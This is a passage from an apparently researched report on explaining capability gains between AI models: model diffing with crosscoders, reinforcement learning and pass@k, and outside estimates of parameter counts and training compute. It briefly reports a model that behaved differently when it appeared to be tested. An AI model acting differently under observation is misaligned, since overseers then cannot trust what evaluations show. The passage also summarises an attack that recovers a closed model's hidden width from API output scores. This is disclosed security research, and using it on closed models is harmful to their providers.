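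Minder and colleagues checked for both errors by measuring how well each feature that was supposedly unique to the chat model could account for the base model's activations. If a feature helped account for both models' activations about equally, it was not unique. They also trained a crosscoder with another method, BatchTopK, which does not penalise the length of the vectors. It allows only a fixed number of active features across a batch of text, so describing one concept twice leaves fewer features for other concepts. Most of the features this crosscoder marked as unique to the chat model passed the check. They included features that responded to harmful requests, to false statements by the user and to questions about the model's own emotions.

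The researchers also tested whether these features affected behaviour. They added features from the chat model to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer this brought the output to the chat model's usual predictions. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap for the first few words of a response and 59% over whole responses. Adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to capture closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses, so the features omitted much of what makes the chat model different.

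Even the improved crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model has started to use in new situations. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents a concept, which makes an old feature look new. Barez and colleagues recommend treating features that seem unique to one model as hypotheses to test. This matters for explaining a jump because a model may improve by learning something new or by making better use of what it had already learned.

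### Comparing models with different designs

Crosscoder studies had mostly compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, but a new release is often a new network. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a small DeepSeek model. Their crosscoder reserves some features for each model, which reduces its bias towards shared features. In tests with artificial data, this method found more of the real differences but generally also more false ones.

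One feature found only in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened the feature, Qwen produced propaganda, and when they suppressed it, Qwen answered more truthfully. They also found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright.

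These interventions show that the features affect behaviour. But most of the features the crosscoder assigned to only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference. Some of the narrower political features appeared in only two of three training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening, followed by other tests. They do not claim to know where in training the features came from.

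Their main examples concern political views, refusals and a model's identity, and none of them explains why one model is better at mathematics or programming. This may be partly because they searched mainly for features that could be a safety concern. A political slant may also be easier to find, because strengthening a single feature can make it obvious in almost any answer, while fixing a difficult bug probably depends on many features working together over a long sequence of steps.

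Developers can use model diffing on their own models. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used it for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card to study how the model came to behave differently when it appeared to be in a test. Anthropic had copies of the model saved during training, so it could follow this change over time. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) similarly uses crosscoders to follow features through successive snapshots of a pre-training run. This could help researchers find when the features linked to a jump formed, but they would still have to show that those features caused it.

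### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose by 62 points during reinforcement learning. The model may have learned new ways to reason, or it may have become more likely to use those the base model already had.

Researchers can investigate this by comparing the two models' pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, when k is large. In an invented test of ten problems, the base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, the model has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four.

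| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a correct answer on the first attempt. But with enough attempts the base model can solve all ten problems, while the trained model can solve only six.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested several open models on problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the earlier versions caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

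A model with so many attempts might guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, with correct reasoning for 23. Guessing is an even less likely explanation in coding, where a program has to pass a series of tests.

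They also found that the base models were already reasonably likely to produce the same reasoning as the trained models. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as researchers then used it, made models better at finding solutions they could already reach but did not give them new ways to reason. Through distillation, however, a model could learn new patterns from a stronger teacher model.

This conclusion may not apply to every model. Many of the models Yue and colleagues tested belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, and one Qwen2.5 model improved greatly even with random rewards and had probably seen some of the test problems in training. However, they found the same pattern in a Llama model. The amount of training is a more serious limitation. One of their coding models had only 832 steps of reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had 10,400. They suggest that longer training, better exploration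 and tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce new abilities.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if training follows a curriculum, in which the choice of problems changes over time. A curriculum could plausibly help because a model trained with GRPO, which strengthens only answers with above-average rewards, learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. If the model first masters easier problems, it may start to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can then build on those successes. After many such rounds, it might solve problems the base model would almost never have solved.

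Much of the disagreement is about solutions that the base model almost never produces. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model has a 30% chance of getting each one right, so it completes the solution about six times in a million attempts. It would usually fail a test that allows 1,024 attempts, even though it can perform every step. If training raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model will complete the solution about 60% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether "ability" means performing the individual steps or solving the whole problem. Pass@k can't settle this because it counts correct answers and doesn't show what changed inside the model.

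### Learning when to reason

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tries to reproduce, inside a base model, the improvement that comes from training it to reason. The base model writes the text, while the trained model's usual behavior determines which kind of reasoning step should come next. The researchers trigger that step by adding a matching pattern of activity taken from the base model itself. If the base model then performs almost as well as the trained one, it must already have been able to carry out the steps but did not use them at the right times.

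The reconstruction recovered very different shares of performance for models trained with reinforcement learning and for models distilled from others, so the two kinds of training seem to teach different things. Yue and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from the models' answers alone. The agreement is encouraging because the two research methods have different weaknesses. A model given many attempts can guess correctly by luck, and the reconstruction does not depend on luck in the same way. But the reconstruction uses the trained model's decisions about what to do next, and making those decisions well may be a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

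The idea also fits much of the earlier research on fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly strengthens or redirects what a model can already do. Minder and colleagues say there is still no conclusive evidence for this. Even if it is true, researchers would still need to explain how the base model acquired the reasoning steps during pre-training.

### How far the explanations reach

The strongest evidence comes from the smallest models and simplest tasks.

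| Model | What researchers explained | Did changing the component change the behaviour? | Did they link it to a point in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, about 227,000 weights | Addition modulo 113 | Yes | Yes |
| Small models with only attention layers | Most in-context learning | Yes | Yes |
| Large models in the 2022 study | Probably part of in-context learning | Not tested by removing heads | Yes, but roughly |
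| Gemma 2 2B | Some chat behaviour, such as refusals | Yes, in part | Only to chat training as a whole |
| Open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters | Political slant and copyright refusals | Yes | No |

None of these studies explains a gain in software engineering or advanced mathematics between two successive frontier models. Barez and colleagues list applications of model diffing to fine-tuning, distillation, different architectures and stages of pre-training, but none to such a gain. Anthropic or OpenAI may have done more than they have published. Model size is only part of the difficulty. Researchers can write down the one correct method for modular addition and look for it, but a model can fix a bug in many ways, and different bugs may require different circuits.

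Outsiders can hardly attempt this work on closed models, because training a crosscoder requires the activations of both models on the same text. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison. Only OpenAI can compare GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra this way, unless it gives someone else access to both.

Researchers can run the test with many attempts without a model's weights, but they need access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and companies usually sell access only to the finished version. Researchers can do both kinds of study on open models, such as DeepSeek's, but the findings may not apply to a closed model that another company trained with different methods.

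Barez and colleagues describe a method for closed models that requires only ordinary access. Kempf and colleagues gave two models the same prompts and had a third model summarise how their answers differed. This approach matched a method that uses internal features on many measures and was better at describing broad differences in behaviour. Such a summary can describe an improvement more precisely than a benchmark score, but it does not show which computation made the new behaviour possible.

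## How do outsiders estimate undisclosed size and training compute?

Without a model's weights, researchers can't study its circuits, but they can try to estimate its parameter count and training compute. If both had risen tenfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scale would be an obvious candidate for much of the gain in capability, whereas better data or methods would have to explain most of it if neither had changed much. OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither figure, so outsiders work from prices, chip counts and the models' own answers. Their estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or three, and sometimes by far more.

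### Training compute from size and data

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it learned from can calculate its training compute. To process one token, a model multiplies a number by each active weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. During training it also makes a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six in all, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the organisation's database of models, gives the rule as:

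training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If training uses the same text twice, its tokens count twice. For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule uses only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would make the estimate about 18 times too high.

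### Training compute from hardware

The second method requires no knowledge of the model itself:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models from 2020, took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation and calculates that the training took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Assuming 50% would make the estimate two thirds higher.

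Epoch AI also had to assume that OpenAI used 16-bit arithmetic, because OpenAI hadn't said so. Precision affects the compute estimate because chips run faster with less precise numbers. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one chip, the estimate could change by a factor of four depending on the precision, which wasn't reported.

The only public figure for GPT-6 Astra's training is that it used more than 100,000 GPUs. If estimators assumed that the run lasted one to four months at 30% to 50% utilisation, their highest estimate of training compute would be nearly seven times their lowest, even if they agreed on the type of chip.

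Epoch AI labels its estimates by how far off they might be. A "confident" estimate has a 90% interval that extends a factor of three in either direction. The factor is ten for a "likely" estimate and about 31 for a "speculative" one. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. With errors that large, an outsider could easily miss a tenfold increase in compute from one model to the next.

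When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. Such an estimate can't help explain a capability jump, because a model that scored higher because of better data would appear to have used more compute. Epoch AI therefore recommends leaving these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores.

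### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and discarded runs

Both formulas work best for a single pre-training run. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers before it learns from any of them, and writing each token takes about two operations per active parameter. If the developer discards three of every four answers, each token the model learns from requires about 14 operations per active parameter instead of six. Outsiders don't know how many tokens the model wrote or how many the developer discarded. The hardware method would include this work if the developer reported the chip time, but the usual utilisation figures may be too high for chips that spend part of their time waiting for software tests to finish.

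Synthetic data makes it unclear what counts as training compute. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could reasonably include the compute used to write the text, or even to train the large model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises this question without settling it. OpenAI generated some of Astra's training data with three earlier models, so two honest accounts of Astra's training compute could differ considerably.

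Estimates of training compute usually leave out discarded runs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the operations needed to train the final version of a system, which excludes earlier experiments. DeepSeek's figure for GPU-hours excluded them too. Media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* indicate that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers.

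### Parameter count from price and speed

A larger model needs more computation for each token it generates, so it is slower and more expensive to run. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used this to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and served each user 100 to 150 tokens a second. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 per million and reached about 55 tokens a second at most, and the original GPT-4 cost $60 per million.

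Erdil had to consider price and speed together, because a provider can cut its costs by serving more users at once, which slows the service for each of them. Assuming a chip costs $3 an hour, he used an internal Epoch AI model to calculate the possible combinations of price and speed for GPT-4 and for hypothetical smaller versions of it. GPT-4o's price and speed matched those of a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters. He warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

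The estimate relies on two numbers that OpenAI had not published. One is GPT-4's size, which Erdil took to be 1.8 trillion parameters, a widely repeated but unofficial figure. If the true figure were 1.2 trillion, an eighth of GPT-4's size would be 150 billion. The other is OpenAI's profit margin. Margins matter even more in his estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A provider might have been able to run the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's price and speed and break even, so Erdil's guess of 400 billion parameters depends partly on his assumption that Anthropic was making a substantial profit.

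Price and speed also depend heavily on active parameters, so a mixture-of-experts model can have a large total parameter count and still be fast. Prices change for many reasons. When OpenAI cut its token prices by 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra, it might have made the model smaller, run it more efficiently or accepted a lower margin.

### Hidden width from output scores

In March 2024 two groups independently found a more exact way to learn something about a closed model's size. Before a model picks its next token, its last hidden layer produces a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. The final layer turns this list into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A typical model might have a width of a few thousand and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

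The scores therefore can't all vary independently. Suppose the hidden layer held only two numbers, x and y, and the scores for four tokens were x, y, x + y and x − y. Someone with enough of these score lists would notice that the first two scores always determine the other two, and could conclude that the width was two without seeing the hidden layer. Researchers can find a real model's width the same way, because once they have collected as many independent score lists as the width, every further list is a combination of earlier ones.

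Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this method on six open models. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The team also recovered the widths of several OpenAI models and worked with the company to confirm that the method worked. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo had a width of about 4,096.

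Width is only a rough guide to parameter count. LLaMA 7B, with about seven billion parameters, also has a width of 4,096, but GPT-3.5 Turbo could have far more parameters if it has many more layers, or many experts in each layer.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces to make the technique harder to use. Finlayson and colleagues hoped providers would keep such access. Customers can also use it to detect unannounced changes to a model and infer what kind of change was made, which would have been useful for explaining capability jumps.

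### Parameter count from rare facts

A newer method estimates a model's parameter count from how many obscure facts it can recall, such as the year a little-known museum opened. The idea is that a model has to store such facts, whereas it can work out the answer to a sum. Earlier research suggests that language models store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and storing one year out of 500 possible years takes about nine bits.

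In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many ask when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. After removing 89 ambiguous questions, Li compared the scores of 93 open models with their known sizes, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Applying this relationship to a closed model's score gives an estimate of its size, which roughly doubles with every five extra points.

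For mixture-of-experts models, the scores correlated more closely with total parameters than with active ones, presumably because facts are stored across all the experts. An estimate from this method therefore shouldn't go into the formula for training compute, which uses the active count.

Ordinary benchmarks are poor measures of a model's size because newer models score higher without being larger. At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two points a month, but Li found no significant change over time in knowledge of rare facts.

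To test the method, Li removed each open model in turn, fitted the line to the others and estimated the missing model's size. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the actual size, and 86% were within a factor of three. Some were far worse, such as about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

### From 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion

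The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly online. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious problems. Li penalised wrong answers, but the code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This mainly helped small models, which guess more, and made the fitted line less steep, so a high score implied a much larger model. They also judged 131 questions to be ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion.

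| Model | Actual size, in billions of parameters | Li's first estimate | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 113 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 589 | 564 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 424 | 760 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 3,121 | 680 |
| GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | 9,659 | 1,458 |

The corrected estimates for the four open models are all within a factor of 1.7 of their actual sizes, but this overstates the method's accuracy, since Li fit the line to open models like these. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have the same number of parameters and differ only in post-training, yet V3's estimate was higher in the first analysis and R1's was higher in the corrected one.

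In a reply, Li tried 12 combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He conceded that at present the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". Sturb and LawrenceC don't consider their own estimate of 1.5 trillion reliable either, though they think the basic idea is sound. Li's revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and reports wide intervals.

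### Estimates for closed models released in 2026

The revised paper gives these estimates for some of the leading closed models of 2026:

| Model | Score on rare facts | Estimated total parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
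| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

The true uncertainty for the largest models is greater than these intervals suggest, because very few of the open models used to fit the line have a trillion parameters or more. Refusals lower the estimates. The size estimate for Opus 4.8 is about a quarter of that for Opus 4.5, which Li attributes to Opus 4.8 saying more often that it doesn't know, so the Opus 4.8 estimate is best read as a minimum.

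Li interprets the ten-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as a real increase in size. That is plausible, but a change in how readily the models guess could explain part of the gap, and the two intervals overlap. Li's table has no estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. OpenAI and Anthropic also haven't released the figures needed to calculate these models' training compute with either formula.

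### Signs of a new base model

The same questions can also provide evidence about whether a release is a new base model or an old one with more post-training. Li took the rare-fact questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often their answers matched. Answers from models trained separately by different companies almost never matched, but those from GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which appear to share weights, matched 56% of the time.

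Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of nine such questions, which fits Anthropic's description of Opus 4.1 as a post-training update. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 agreed on none of 15, so Anthropic probably changed the base model substantially between them. Successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 also rarely agreed. These samples are small, and the test can't distinguish a model trained from scratch from an old base model with extensive further pre-training. Still, it provides some evidence about whether the base model changed, which Anthropic's system cards often leave unclear.

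### Leaks and executives' remarks

Leaks and public remarks can narrow these ranges, but people often quote them as if they were measurements. The 1.8 trillion figure for GPT-4 is one example. Another comes from a discussion of GPT-4.5's pre-training, quoted on the web page *GPT 4.5*, in which OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, describes "aiming for another 10x jump". He is referring to the intended scale of the training, which may differ from the scale achieved, and he gives no starting figure.

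The same page suggests that GPT-4.5's price probably reflects its size. It lists output at $150 per million tokens for GPT-4.5 and $15 for GPT-4o, a tenfold difference. Erdil gives a price of $10 for a later version of GPT-4o, which would make the difference fifteenfold. If someone assumed that size was proportional to price, their estimate of GPT-4.5's size relative to GPT-4o's would depend on which GPT-4o price they used.

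Chip counts and leaked spending figures can both be hard to interpret. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring well over a million GPUs online by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks the total probably included older chips, which do much less work per hour. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute to train models in 2024, plus $1 billion in "research compute amortization". Epoch AI assumed that the second item was one year's share of a cost spread over two years, which makes the total $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion.

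### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Outsiders can sometimes tell which of two models used more compute even when they can't estimate either figure precisely. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend.

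Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that used to need $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million of pre-training, with the same $2 million of post-training. These are round numbers, and the true saving varies by benchmark.

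OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have required more experiments, training data and time than OpenAI had while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. OpenAI's total spending on compute for GPT-5, including experiments, was probably still higher than for GPT-4.5.

If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. An outsider estimating compute from benchmark scores would probably have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Li's results suggest that benchmark scores can also mislead about size, since GPT-5 did slightly worse than the older GPT-4.1 at recalling rare facts.

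Epoch AI also predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs once it had learned to use the new methods at scale, and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra's training run as its largest, which fits the prediction. But GPT-5 showed that a large gain doesn't require a larger run, so Astra's compute doesn't by itself explain why it is better than Sol.

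## How much of the progress comes from compute, and how much from better methods?

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still got a better model for many tasks, so its methods must have improved. Researchers measure the combined effect of compute and methods as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, its methods are ten times as efficient, and each of its training runs counts as having used ten times as much compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes better training data as well as better algorithms in its definition of better methods.

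### Different routes to the same score

Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark and its successor scores 69%, a gain that would take ten times the compute if the methods stayed the same. The developer could have achieved it in any of these ways:

| | Training compute | Efficiency of methods | Effective compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Larger run | 10 | 1 | 10 | 69% |
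| Better methods | 1 | 10 | 10 | 69% |
| Some of each | 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 69% |

Suppose a new model scores as well as the old methods would with ten times the old model's compute. Dividing ten by the actual increase in compute gives the efficiency gain, but this requires knowing how much compute went into both models. The scores alone can't rule out any combination of compute increase and efficiency gain that multiplies to ten, including a training run half as large with methods 20 times as efficient. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More test scores wouldn't help, because every combination predicts the same scores, and outsiders' compute estimates are often too rough to show which combination is correct.

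Outsiders sometimes know how much compute was used to train a model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. That gain must have come from better methods and data rather than more compute.

### A regression on 809 models

With many models, researchers can estimate how much compute usually contributes. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They normalised the scores so that random guessing earns zero, then fitted this equation:

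ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term measures progress that all developers shared, the developer term measures a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce", and the model term is whatever remains.

Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so its odds rise to 2.2 to 1, a score of 69%. A model that scores 90% would rise only to about 95%.

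The same equation can express the gain from better methods as an equivalent increase in compute. After allowing for compute and developer, models from the last period, which began in July 2024, had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first period, which ended in September 2023. Achieving the same gain with compute alone would take about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). Between the midpoints of the two periods, this is equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 each year.

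The differences between companies are even larger. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Some of that advantage may come from compute used to train other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but it relied on a teacher that had already been trained. Microsoft's Phi models, which Epoch AI cites as an example of what synthetic data can achieve, may have benefited similarly.

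### Why compute explains 32% of one thing and 88% of another

A Shapley calculation like the one for changes A and B attributes 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models to compute. It attributes 47% to factors specific to individual models, and the rest to developers and shared progress. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute accounts for 45% and model-specific factors for 36%.

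Part of the model term reflects gaps in the data. The leaderboard that supplied most of the models included 770 models built on 211 base models. When Mertens and colleagues had no token count for a fine-tuned version, they used the count for its base model, so the regression couldn't separate the effect of the extra training from other features specific to that model.

At the frontier, compute matters far more. The researchers attribute 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to compute, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Between the two, the normalised score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and their estimate of training compute rose about 5,000-fold. The gain in log-odds divides as follows:

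| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 |

By this estimate, compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 was an inefficient model for its developer and date.

The percentages differ because a factor can explain a difference between models only to the extent that it varies between them. When compute increases 5,000-fold, it explains most of the difference. It would explain none of the difference between two models trained with the same compute, even though ten times more compute would help either of them just as much.

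Below the frontier, better methods mattered more than compute. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a normalised score of 15% fell 50-fold, and developers' own techniques contributed about as much to this drop as shared progress did.

### Two doubtful compute figures

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used a figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. That looks high, since even GPT-5 would have needed only about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue OpenAI's earlier trend. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 were a tenth of the estimate, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, but it would still account for most of the gain.

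The researchers recognised that such figures were very uncertain, so they repeated the analysis without them and again concluded that compute was the main cause of progress at the frontier. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, for which they give 10^25.8 FLOP. This matches what the formula gives when all of the model's parameters are counted. The formula requires counting only the active parameters, which gives about 10^24.5 FLOP, or one eighteenth as much.

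The error changes the result considerably. From Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, the score rose from 30.2% to 73.2%, a gain of 1.8 in log-odds. (The paper's table gives the total as 2.5, which doesn't match these scores.) Mertens and colleagues attribute 1.5 to compute. With the active parameter count and the same slope, compute contributes about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the gain. This correction is rough, since a proper one would require checking every mixture-of-experts model and refitting the regression. But the check does not show that the main result holds without the guessed figures.

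The slope is uncertain too. When the researchers analysed only the larger models from major developers, ten times as much compute added 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 for the smaller ones. With a slope of 0.47, tenfold compute would raise a 50% score to 61% instead of 69%, and shared progress would be equivalent to about 50 times the compute instead of 7.5. If the slope is lower, then, much more of the progress is due to methods rather than compute. But 50 is not a better estimate than 7.5, because this group had only 61 models and random errors in the compute figures tend to make a slope look flatter than it is.

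### What the regression leaves out

The researchers repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, with a share of 73% to 75%, but shared progress was higher, at 11-fold. Their main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on MMLU-Pro alone, although both analyses used many of the same compute figures.

More seriously, Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use when answering. Adding them back made progress at the frontier less dependent on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Their figures also leave out much of the compute used for reinforcement learning. Both omissions matter because Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training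 compute would.

The sample ends in March 2025, before the release of GPT-5. The finding that compute explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance therefore applies mainly to the period when developers improved their models by scaling up pre-training.

### Developers choose compute with their methods in mind

Estimates of how much progress comes from better methods can be biased even when the compute figures are perfect, because developers don't choose the size of a training run at random. They first test their methods in small experiments and then decide how much compute to use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the bias can go in either direction.

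If the companies with the best methods also run the largest training runs, a regression will attribute some of the benefit of their methods to compute. But a company with much better methods may not need a large run to beat its rivals. If it uses less compute than they do, the regression will underestimate the benefit of compute and overestimate progress in methods. In Whitfill's simulations, a true efficiency gain of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when larger datasets went with better methods, and as 93% when they went with worse methods.

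Whitfill criticised a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which estimated that methods became about three times as efficient each year. The study found that adding data reduced loss much more slowly than in controlled experiments, with an exponent of 0.04 instead of 0.37. If selection caused the whole discrepancy, the study overstated progress about ninefold. He calls this estimate a first pass, since the studies differed in many other ways.

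The developer terms in the 2026 regression control for lasting differences between companies, but not for the bias that arises when a company improves its methods and enlarges its training runs at the same time, as the leading developers usually do.

### Estimating the slope with the methods held fixed

In their 2025 work on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues used a different approach. They took three families of Llama models from Meta. Each family contained four models of different sizes, trained with the same methods and similar data, so differences within a family showed what compute does by itself. They described capability as:

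capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of compute and b is the quality of the methods. On average, k was 0.168 across the families. Using this value for frontier models in general, the researchers found that b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

That estimate is very sensitive to k. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold improvement a year, and using Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but have no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. They also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

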